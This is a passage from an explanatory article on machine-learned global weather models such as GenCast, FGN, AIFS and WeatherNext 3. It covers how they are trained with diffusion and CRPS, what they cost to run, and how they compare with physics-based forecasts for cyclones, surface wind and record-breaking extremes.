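GenCast outputs one possible next state instead of an average of the possible states. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the program adds random noise to a real 12-hour change in the weather from ERA5. The amount of noise ranges from a trace to enough to hide the change entirely. The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the two previous states, and learns to recover the clean change.

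The training loss is again a weighted squared error, so the network still outputs an average, but only over the futures that fit the noisy picture. The storm shows how this helps. Let Z be +1 for the northern track and −1 for the southern, and let y be the value of Z after adding noise of typical size σ. The guess with the lowest squared error is then:

$$E[Z \mid y] = \tanh\left(\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

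The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. At σ = 80, the strongest noise GenCast uses in forecasting, y = 50 gives a guess of 0.008, which is almost the midpoint, with its two weak storms. When σ has fallen to 0.5, a y of only 0.8 gives a guess of 0.997, which is almost entirely the northern track.

GenCast forecasts each 12-hour step by starting with pure noise and removing it in 20 stages, using the network's latest guess at each stage. If a storm could follow either of two tracks, random features of the noise tip the early guesses slightly towards one, and the later stages build on that until a single full-strength storm is left. Different noise can produce the other track. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the whole process with new noise gives an ensemble. The ensemble's members also start from slightly different states, which Price and colleagues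 took from the ensemble of assimilations behind ERA5.

GenCast uses GraphCast's encoder and decoder, with a transformer in between. A transformer is a network that learns how much weight each node should give to the others, and GenCast's limits this to nodes within 32 links on the mesh. The design's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since each 12-hour step takes 39 runs of the network and a 15-day forecast takes 1,170.

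### Training directly on CRPS

A simpler way to get an ensemble is to feed random numbers into an ordinary one-pass network and train it on CRPS, the score for whole ensembles. ECMWF took this route for the ensemble version of its own learned system, the AIFS, and Google DeepMind took it for GenCast's successor. The program runs the network twice from the same state with different random numbers, which gives two forecasts, x₁ and x₂. For an outcome y, the fair version of CRPS is:

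$$\frac{|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

At point 2 in the storm example, the pressure drop will be either 40 or 0. If both runs always give 20, the loss is 20. If each run gives 40 or 0 at random, the loss is 40 when both runs are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise, so it averages 10. The loss is now lower for a network that predicts one definite outcome in each run and varies between runs about as much as the weather does.

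Lang and colleagues noticed a flaw in this formula. If x₁ is exactly right, the terms with x₂ cancel out, so the second forecast can take any value without affecting the loss. They solved this with an "almost fair" score that combines 95 per cent fair CRPS and 5 per cent ordinary CRPS.

A deeper problem is that CRPS is calculated separately at each point on the map. A network that placed storms at points 2 and 4 independently, each with a 50% chance, would score as well as one that always placed a single storm at one of the two points with equal probability, but half of its maps would show two full-strength storms or none.

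*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN (functional generative network), a Google DeepMind model that mostly avoids this. At each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and uses them to rescale the values passing through every layer of the network, in the same way all over the globe. This changes the network slightly at random, much as ECMWF randomly varies parts of the parametrisations in its physics ensemble. For a given starting state, the random variation in the forecast's 87 million numbers depends on only these 32, so changing one of them can shift a whole storm north, but FGN cannot vary each point independently.

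Alet and colleagues present this as the likely explanation but say that it guarantees nothing. Their evidence is that FGN also does well on scores it was not trained on. They scored forecasts of averages and maxima over regions of 120 to 3,800 km, which would be less accurate if the values forecast for neighbouring places were inconsistent. FGN beat GenCast in at least 99 per cent of comparisons.

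FGN consists of four networks of about 180 million parameters each, trained separately from different random starting values. Each supplies a quarter of the ensemble, to reflect uncertainty about the network itself. One of the original four produced some unstable forecasts in validation, so the team trained a replacement. Individual forecasts can show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the model's internal mesh, especially in humidity high in the atmosphere. Google announced the model's release as WeatherNext 2 on 17 November 2025 (Google, *WeatherNext 2*, 2025).

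The AIFS began as a single-forecast model trained on squared error (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). It uses graph networks for the encoder and decoder and a transformer in between. ECMWF made it operational on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, later that year. The ensemble network has 229 million parameters and a grid spacing of about 30 km (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and then on its own operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. Unlike FGN, AIFS ENS draws separate random numbers for each point of its internal grid.

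ECMWF had tried diffusion first. Lang and Magnusson report that the CRPS model was more accurate in tests, and it needs only one run of the network per step. The single run makes it practical to train on longer forecasts, up to three days for AIFS ENS.

### WeatherNext 3 and AIFS v2

Until 2026, nearly all the leading global models learned only from analyses, so they reproduced the errors in those analyses. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced WeatherNext 3 on 3 September. The model is a larger FGN that also uses observations. It takes in hourly images from geostationary satellites, so it can issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours.

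In an example from *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the latest ECMWF analysis available at 14:00 UTC is the one for 06:00. WeatherNext 3 starts from ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. The physics model still supplies the full three-dimensional state, and the images update it. Other groups are trying to forecast without the analysis.

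The model produces 64 forecasts, each 15 days long. It forecasts surface variables every hour on a grid of a tenth of a degree, as fine as ECMWF's physics ensemble. Separate outputs cover satellite-based estimates of rainfall, tropical cyclones, and the temperature and humidity that weather stations measure. The station output works for any place on Earth, given its height and whether it is on land or at sea. At first this output was badly biased in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The team fixed much of this by adding 2,000 made-up stations per hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts, both of which rely on physics-based models.

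WeatherNext 3 has not fully solved the problem of separate grading. Individual forecasts contain hexagonal patterns, most visibly in rainfall. In the station output, temperatures jump at the end of every six-hour step, when the model draws new random numbers, and a single forecast can be slightly too warm or too cold over the whole globe. Rasp and colleagues say that the loss allows the model to "cheat" on how errors at different places are related. Medians and probabilities from the whole ensemble are largely free of these faults, so the faults matter most to users who need one coherent sequence of weather, for example to drive a flood model.

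AIFS v2 went live in May 2026, together with Cycle 50r1 of the physics model. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other outside models at the same time. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) lists new forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, and another level in the stratosphere.

The upgrade also replaced a workaround in the ensemble. Like GraphCast, the AIFS predicts changes and adds them to the current state. When a storm moves, the predicted change has to erase it exactly from its old position, or any remnant carries over into the next step. The first version of AIFS ENS dealt with this by smoothing the old state to a grid of about 310 km before adding the change. The new version drops the smoothing and instead uses a loss that covers several spatial scales.

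The joint launch was necessary because the old AIFS was less accurate with the new physics code. When ECMWF started AIFS v1 from Cycle 50r1 analyses, the model's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent because the new code described the same atmosphere differently. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v2 on several months of experimental data from the new cycle, which removed the added error except for a small amount in the Arctic.

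### Running time and energy

The table compares computing requirements. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Chips differ in speed, so the training figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Forecast | Time to run | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics) | 10 days, 9 km grid | about an hour on 11,664 processor cores | none |
| GraphCast | 10 days, 28 km grid | under 1 minute on one TPU | about 900 chip-days |
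| GenCast | 15 days, 28 km grid | about 8 minutes on one TPU | about 160 chip-days |
| FGN | 15 days, 28 km grid | just under 1 minute on one TPU | about 1,960 chip-days for all four networks |

The running times are for a single forecast, but an ensemble's members can run at the same time on separate chips. A physics-based ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors, according to *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions with state-of-the-art accuracy* (Price and Willson, 2024).

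Much of the saving in computation comes from updating fewer points in fewer steps. GraphCast has 37 vertical levels and a coarser grid than the IFS, and it covers six hours in a single step, while the IFS needs dozens. Over a ten-day forecast, the IFS updates more than 900 times as many points. A physics-based model could not simply adopt six-hour steps, because its formulas assume that conditions change little within a step, but a network can be trained to predict the net result of six hours directly.

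Estimates of the energy saved depend on what they include. ECMWF (2025) says that the AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics model to make a forecast. In a talk, Chantry (2023) put the cost of one high-resolution physics forecast at $90 and that of a Pangu-Weather forecast at less than a cent. Neither figure covers training. Thomas Rieutord looked at a full year of operation in a study for the journal *Weather*. *AI weather models use at least 21 times less energy* (2026) reports that the learned models were at least 21 times more efficient, despite the large amount of energy needed to train them.

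Chantry put the computing cost of making the ERA5 training data at $7.4 million, as much as about 82,000 of those $90 forecasts. ECMWF paid this once, and every model trained on ERA5 benefits. The starting state is a continuing expense, because each forecast from GraphCast or the AIFS needs a physics-based analysis to start from.

### How much physics is built in

GraphCast has almost no physics built into it. It does not include the equations of motion from the previous section, and no part of its code enforces conservation of mass or energy or links the wind to differences in pressure. The network learned from ERA5 whatever parts of these laws it reproduces.

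GraphCast's design includes some general assumptions about the atmosphere. It assumes that the next state depends only on the last two, and that influences spread from place to place along the links of the mesh. The same rules apply everywhere, so any difference between places has to come from inputs such as latitude, the height of the ground and the angle of the sun. For example, the deflection of the wind by the Earth's rotation varies with latitude, and the network has to learn how. The network predicts the change over the next six hours, which is added to the current weather. Most of these assumptions would also hold for smoke in a room or waves in a tank, and Lam and colleagues took the general architecture from earlier networks that simulated fluids and other materials.

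In a 2025 version of the single-forecast AIFS, ECMWF added hard limits in the final layers to keep certain outputs within physically possible bounds, for example by ruling out negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that this substantially improved precipitation forecasts. AIFS ENS initially lacked these limits and forecast traces of rain over deserts, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours. Version 2 applies the limits to the ensemble as well, which reduces the problem.

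Such limits catch impossible values but not an implausible circulation. In the tropics, air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south, a pattern called the Hadley circulation. The previous version of the single-forecast AIFS got this pattern wrong, with vertical winds that were much too strong at the top of the atmosphere. AIFS v2 forms it correctly and at about the right strength. Clare and colleagues note that the correction did not lead directly to better verification scores, so anyone who looked only at the scores could easily have missed the error.

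## How much more accurate the learned weather forecasts are

Before Google DeepMind published GraphCast in 2022, physics-based systems were the most accurate for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Earlier neural networks had begun to approach the accuracy of the IFS, but only for a few variables and up to about a week ahead. GraphCast had lower errors than ECMWF's single physics forecast, HRES, on about 90 per cent of the targets in its test. A year later, GenCast outscored ECMWF's physics ensemble, ENS, on about 97 per cent of the targets in its own test.

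### The GraphCast and GenCast tests

The GraphCast test covered five variables at 13 pressure levels and four more near the surface, for 69 combinations of variable and height. Testing each at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to ten days, gave 1,380 targets. Lam and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

The GraphCast team tested the network on 2018, a year it had not seen in training, and scored each model against its own analysis so that both started with zero error. They started GraphCast only at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 uses no later observations than HRES does, which removes the advantage that Pangu-Weather may have had. The start times still differed at longer lead times, because HRES forecasts from those hours stop at 3.75 days and the team had to use the 00:00 and 12:00 runs beyond that.

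GraphCast beat HRES, the physics model, by a statistically significant margin on 89.9 per cent of targets. Most of HRES's wins were in the stratosphere. Without the 50 hPa level, GraphCast's share of significant wins rises to 96.9 per cent, and without the 100 hPa level as well, it rises to 99.7 per cent. The share therefore depends a good deal on which targets are counted, and it doesn't measure how large the wins are. For the pressure pattern at 500 hPa, GraphCast's error was 7 to 14 per cent lower than that of HRES.

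The GenCast test compared 50 forecasts from the network with 50 from ENS throughout 2019. It covered 44 combinations of variable and height at 30 lead times, or 1,320 targets, and scored them by CRPS. Price and colleagues report in their preprint that GenCast did significantly better on 97.4 per cent of targets (the version in *Nature* gives 97.2), and on 99.8 per cent at lead times beyond 36 hours. Its margins were often widest in the first three to five days, at 10 to 30 per cent for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. ENS had a small advantage because its starting states used up to two hours more of observations.

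The same paper reports that an ensemble made by varying GraphCast's starting state beat ENS on only 27 per cent of targets. GraphCast had a clear lead in single forecasts, but learned models were well behind in ensembles until researchers trained one for that purpose.

### Operational forecasts at ECMWF and NOAA

The networks' developers ran both tests on weather from past years. ECMWF's figures are closer to what users get, because the centre built both the IFS and the AIFS and runs them side by side every day. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AIFS is more accurate for most variables, near the surface and higher up, with errors typically 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range. It also makes fewer large errors, for example in temperature near the ground in calm winter weather. The IFS was a strong baseline, since it had just received its biggest upgrade in over a decade.

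ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which assesses the forecasts for the member states, noted that the learned forecasts change less from one run to the next, and that the AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. The IFS has the finer grid, and ECMWF still calls it indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

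In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began operating the AIGFS, a learned counterpart to its physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). NOAA estimates that the AIGFS needs 0.3 per cent of the computing that the GFS does, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article from the Miami television station Local 10. The ensemble version of the AIGFS has shown "considerable promise" for hurricanes compared with the GFS. But the GFS is easier to beat than the IFS, and its hurricane forecasts in 2025 were its worst in more than two decades.

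Brightband's public *Operational WeatherBench* now ranks learned and physics-based models on live forecasts and updates the scores daily. Live scoring is a stricter test than a rerun of 2018 or 2019, because developers cannot tune a model to weather that has not happened yet, and every model has to start from data available at the time. Google cites it as the independent benchmark for WeatherNext 3. The company's headline figure for that model is its best case, a CRPS for rainfall 50 per cent lower than that of physics-based forecasts. Google measured this against satellite estimates of rainfall, which WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict and the physics models were not.

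### Tropical cyclones

A cyclone forecast mainly predicts the track, which is the path of the storm's centre, and the intensity, which is the storm's strongest sustained wind. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast of both every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare each forecast with the "best track", their reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error of the official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 as 37 km at 12 hours ahead and 300 km at five days ahead.

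NHC forecasters used learned models in real time for the first time that season. The best of them was Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The table shows how its ensemble average performed in 2025.

| | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours | Level with the official forecast, except at 12 and 96 hours, when the official forecast was better |
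| Eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast and every blend of models from 48 to 120 hours | Best single model from 12 to 48 hours; physics-based hurricane models were better from 60 to 120 hours |

The official forecast is a hard standard to beat. People write it after studying many models, which in 2025 included Google's, so a model that only matches it could still be clearly more accurate than the physics models. The Atlantic track results against physics models alone were mixed. ECMWF's physics model ranked in the middle of the field up to three days ahead, but its accuracy was close to that of Google's model at four and five days.

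A hurricane season is also a small sample, so one storm can shift the averages noticeably. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison leaves out the first two because Google's model was not yet available. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm that October, after the GFS had wrongly forecast that it would turn away before reaching the island. Local 10 reports that Melissa alone raised the GFS's average track error for the season by roughly 20 to 30 per cent for forecasts four to seven days ahead. According to NOAA slides, Google's model had the best track forecasts for Melissa and was "comparable to or slightly better than" the official forecast.

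The track results for 2026 are stronger. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's track errors were as much as 30 per cent lower than the NHC's at five days. Google's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the NHC's, and HCCA, a blend that corrects each of its component models for recent errors, was more accurate than both.

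Hurricane Isaias followed the same pattern when it hit Florida in October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, writes that Google's model predicted a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first predicted one towards southeastern Louisiana. The NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength more accurately. Forecasters told her they were uneasy because they could not explain why the network was right, but they used it alongside other models.

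A larger independent test by a team at the University at Albany, published in *Geophysical Research Letters*, covered 385 tropical cyclones around the world between June 2022 and May 2026. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, Google's model was more accurate overall than NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It predicted rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 56 km/h within 24 hours, as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms.

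The Albany team also found that the model tends to underestimate storms' peak strength. Its accuracy varies between ocean basins, and its ensemble is too narrow, so it gives too little probability to unusual outcomes. These faults matter more than one would guess from the averages, because the strongest storms do the most damage and a forecast that underestimates a storm may delay an evacuation.

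ECMWF's AIFS was much worse at forecasting intensity. In 2025 it forecast storm tracks better than the physics-based IFS, but its wind forecasts were no better than a no-skill baseline. The IFS also had little or no skill at intensity in either basin, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks. Both are global models with grids too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core well. The AIFS was also trained on ERA5, in which hurricanes are already too weak, and training it to minimize average error smooths out the strongest winds.

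Google's model has a grid almost as coarse, at 28 km, but it avoids much of the problem because its training data included the recorded maximum winds of past storms. Meteorologists had regarded very fine grids as the main way to improve intensity forecasts, since physics code has to represent the storm's core to simulate it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports good results even from a smaller version with a 111 km grid, and calls it an open research question how the models achieve this.

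ECMWF has since found a simple way to reduce these errors. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) left the AIFS unchanged and trained a second, smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the AIFS's errors from the forecast track, the forecast intensity and the weather around the storm. They tested it on storms from 2025. On average the uncorrected winds were too weak by almost 29 knots (54 km/h), and the correction reduced this to about 2 knots. The typical size of the error fell by a factor of three, to around 11 knots, which is statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's model. In cases of rapid intensification the error fell from about 70 knots to 23. Every system in the comparison still underestimated the peak of some of these storms.

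### Wind at 9,246 weather stations

The clearest result against the AIFS concerns ordinary wind. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's two operational ensembles with wind speeds measured ten metres above the ground at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The study used the first weeks of data to fit corrections to the forecasts, so its scores cover the 79 days from 13 September. Before these corrections, the IFS forecasts were significantly better at every lead time from one to 15 days. The CRPS of the AIFS was around 4 per cent higher, and the error of its median forecast was around 3 per cent higher.

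The advantage varied by station. One day ahead, the IFS was significantly better at about 35 per cent of stations and the AIFS at about 29 per cent, with no clear difference at the rest. Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a forecast made up of the station's 50 most recent measurements. Their main fault was overconfidence. The ensemble members were too close together, so the measured wind often fell outside their range. Each forecast is for the nearest grid point, whose value represents an area many kilometres across and may fit poorly at a station in a sheltered valley or on an exposed headland.

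Weather services usually deal with such local errors by post-processing, a statistical correction that they apply after the model has run. Kocsis and Baran tried two methods. The first, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the 50 forecasts with a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. Two short formulas set the curve's centre μ and its width σ:

$$\mu = a + b^2\,\bar{f}, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2$$

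Here f̄ is the average of the ensemble and S² is its variance. For each station and lead time, the program chooses the values of a, b, c and d that would have given the lowest CRPS over the previous 60 days. These four numbers are easy to interpret. Suppose the ensemble forecasts 6 metres per second with a spread of 0.5 at a sheltered station, and the past 60 days gave a = 0.5, b² = 0.6, c² = 1 and d² = 2. The corrected centre is 0.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.1 metres per second, and the corrected variance is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is a spread of about 1.2. The new forecast is therefore lower and much less certain.

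The second method, quantile regression, does not assume a bell curve. It estimates 50 separate points of the distribution, such as the speed that the wind will stay below nine times out of ten. To find each point it minimises the "pinball loss", where y is the measured value, q the forecast quantile and τ the desired probability:

$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

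For τ = 0.9, a measurement 2 units above the forecast adds 1.8 to the total, and one 2 units below adds 0.2. The total is lowest when about one measurement in ten is above the forecast. Kocsis and Baran fitted flexible curves that predict each quantile of the wind speed (on a logarithmic scale) from the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and constrained the curves not to cross. This method has many more parameters than EMOS, too many to fit with 60 days of data from one station, so they pooled data from stations with similar winds and forecast errors, forming 100 groups.

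Both corrections improved the two ensembles and removed most of the difference between the ensembles. The table gives the CRPS skill of the AIFS relative to the IFS, in per cent. A negative number means the AIFS was worse.

| Forecasts compared | One day ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −4.6 | −3.7 |
| After EMOS | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| After quantile regression | −2.8 | 0.0 |

After correction with EMOS, the IFS was significantly more accurate only up to day 4 and at day 15. The share of stations with a significant difference one day ahead fell from 64 to 25 per cent. In the tropics, the AIFS was the better model at more stations than the IFS at every lead time. Most of the raw gap therefore came from errors that EMOS can remove by fitting four numbers per station. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the finer grid of the IFS may explain part of that gap.

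These results are hard to reconcile with ECMWF's own. The Technical Advisory Committee noted in October 2025 that the AIFS was ahead of the IFS on ten-metre wind, especially over Europe and in flat terrain. In its paper on the AIFS ensemble, ECMWF also found it better in the tropics and the rest of the northern hemisphere. That paper used forecasts from February to September 2024, before the upgrade that improved the IFS's wind forecasts, which may explain some of the disagreement. The choice of stations also matters, and Kocsis and Baran's are unevenly spread, with more than 7,500 north of 20°N. Their scores cover only one autumn, and ECMWF has since replaced both models. The two systems are probably close on surface wind, with the ranking depending on the place, the season and the version.

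Nearly all published comparisons use raw forecasts, but many users see post-processed ones. In this study, post-processing shrank the IFS's lead in wind. If it shrinks the AIFS's lead in temperature as much, users who keep the physics model would lose less accuracy than the headline figure of 5 to 15 per cent. Kocsis and Baran believe they are the first to examine post-processed forecasts from the AIFS ensemble, so for other variables this is still a guess.

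### Lead time in years of progress

Physics-based forecasts have gained about one day of useful lead time per decade, or a tenth of a day per year. Dividing a gain in lead time by this rate converts it into years of progress:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{gain in days}}{0.1 \text{ days per year}}$$

A 12-hour gain equals about five years of progress in forecasting. Pangu-Weather gained 10 to 15 hours over the IFS for most variables, which equals about four to six years of progress.

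ECMWF's figure for the AIFS is a reduction in error, so it takes one more step. If errors grow by a fraction r per day, a forecast whose error is lower by a fraction s is ahead by:

$$\text{gain in days} = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

If errors grow by a fifth per day, a 5 per cent reduction is equivalent to gaining 0.28 days, and a 15 per cent reduction to gaining 0.89 days. That would put the AIFS about three to nine years ahead of the IFS. If errors grow by a tenth per day, the same reductions would put it five to 17 years ahead, so these estimates are only a rough guide.

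Google DeepMind makes the same kind of conversion for cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as accurate as the best earlier models' two-day forecasts, an average gain of more than 24 hours. Google equates this gain with a decade of progress, based on how quickly cyclone forecasts have improved over the past 20 years.

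These figures can't be used to predict when the physics code would catch up, because the learned models keep improving too, partly because better physics code gives them better analyses to learn from and start from. The improvement of a day per decade is for the pressure pattern at 500 hPa, and other variables have improved at other rates. Rain forecasts have improved slowly, and even the large IFS upgrade of 2024 made them at most 1 per cent better.

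## Record-breaking weather and a warmer climate

Average scores over a year mostly reflect ordinary weather, because ordinary days far outnumber extreme ones. But people need forecasts most on extreme days, and a warming climate breaks heat records increasingly often. Physics code should have an advantage on such days, because its equations of motion are the same at 45 °C as at 25 °C. A network fitted to ERA5 is trained only on past weather, and that training does not determine its output for conditions beyond those in the data. The advantage is partial, since modellers have also tuned the physics code's parametrisations to past weather.

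*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that suggest the concern is reasonable. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on a simple chaotic system that Lorenz devised in 1963. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered all of the system's states, but did very badly in any region missing from the data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained the weather network FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones, and it struggled to predict Category 5 storms.

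### The records of 2018 and 2020

The largest published test of this concern is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026). The study defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. It included every record in 2018 and 2020 on land outside Antarctica. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

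The team compared HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all days, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES, as in earlier studies. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lower RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. HRES was more accurate on these events even though the learned models started from ERA5, which uses later observations.

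The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The learned models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about the right number, and its errors grew much less with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They expected learned ensembles to have the same problem because these train on the same data. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

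### Why an ideal forecast can fail on records

Several replies came out in October 2026. One objection is that the test used days chosen because they turned out extreme. GraphCast and the other networks in the test are built to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average will look poor on such days.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 39 °C. The best forecast of the mean is 38 °C. A second forecaster ignores these probabilities and predicts 41 °C every time this situation comes up.

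| Forecast | RMSE on all days | Average error on record days | RMSE on record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C, the true mean | 2.8 | −3 | 3.2 |
| 41 °C | 4.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The second forecaster is much worse overall but scores much better on the record days, because scoring only those days ignores the days when it forecast a record that did not happen. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

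The average error of the ideal forecast also grows with the margin. On days above 39 °C it is −3 degrees, and on days above 41 °C it is −4. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the general result. Let Z be the outcome, μ its mean given everything the forecaster knows, r the record, s the usual variation of local extremes from year to year, and k the number of such units by which the outcome must exceed the record. The average error on the selected days is then:

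$$b(k) = \mu - E[Z \mid Z > r + ks] < 0$$

Raising k discards the mildest of the selected outcomes, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same, while μ does not change. The error therefore becomes more negative even if the forecast has no cap. This result holds for one forecast situation at a time, and real data mix many. It means that the growing underprediction is not evidence of a cap, but it does not prove that the networks have none.

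Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still performed better. They also found that HRES correctly forecast more records than GraphCast for the same share of false alarms. These checks support their conclusion better than the headline result does, but they depend on which data are treated as the truth.

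### Misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-wrote one of the October papers, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three learned models on records in 2022. It used versions of the learned models adapted for operational use and graded all four models against the same ECMWF analysis. The table pools lead times from one to ten days.

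| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records missed | 47% | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Heat record forecasts that were false alarms | 65% | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| Wind records missed | 62% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Wind record forecasts that were false alarms | 62% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora only 0.4 times as many. When Biegert and colleagues evaluated only the records that occurred, HRES again scored best. They then used a score that covers every case but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. At longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse on this score than all three networks.

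That score is not neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the record. Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on the user. A study that Messori and colleagues cite compared the economic value of HRES and the AIFS for forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES tended to be worth more where protection is cheap compared with the loss it prevents, because it misses fewer events, while the AIFS tended to be worth more where protection is expensive.

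Biegert and colleagues also measured how well each model's forecasts distinguish extreme situations from ordinary ones, separately from how far the forecast values are off. The models distinguished them about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which did worst. Most of the difference between HRES and the networks therefore comes from how readily each one forecasts an extreme value, which a statistical correction can change. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same correction to every model before scoring it. After correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The study fitted its corrections to the same cases it scored, so its results measure how much information the forecasts contain, not what a weather service would achieve with them.

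### When the reference data change

Like the GraphCast team, Zhang and colleagues graded each model against its own analysis (ERA5 for the networks and ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES), so the models were tested on partly different events. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for a fixed set of records that they identified in ERA5.

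| Records | Graded against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | ECMWF's operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | ECMWF's operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, both rows score the same forecasts of the same events, but HRES goes from clearly worst to clearly best. The two analyses come from different versions of the IFS on different grids, about 31 km for ERA5 and 9 km for the operational one, and their typical temperatures differ. In a mountain valley that ERA5 blends with the surrounding slopes, for example, its temperature might be 2 degrees lower than that of the finer analysis. A network trained on ERA5 would then be 2 degrees too cool against the finer analysis even if it predicted the weather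 perfectly, and HRES would be 2 degrees too warm against ERA5. The same reversal appears on ordinary days. It also persists when both HRES and the network have forecast a heat record, so it affects one of the checks that Zhang and colleagues relied on.

The choice of data also determines which events count as records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 7,754 heat records in ERA5 for 2020 and 4,102 in the operational analysis, with only 2,548 in both.

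Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with networks adapted for operational use, grading all the forecasts against the operational analysis, and HRES still outperformed them. But that analysis comes from the same code as HRES, which probably gives HRES some advantage. The evidence that physics code forecasts heat records better is therefore weak. The evidence is firmer for the speed of record winds, because HRES had the lowest error whichever data the team used to select the events or grade the forecasts.

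### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

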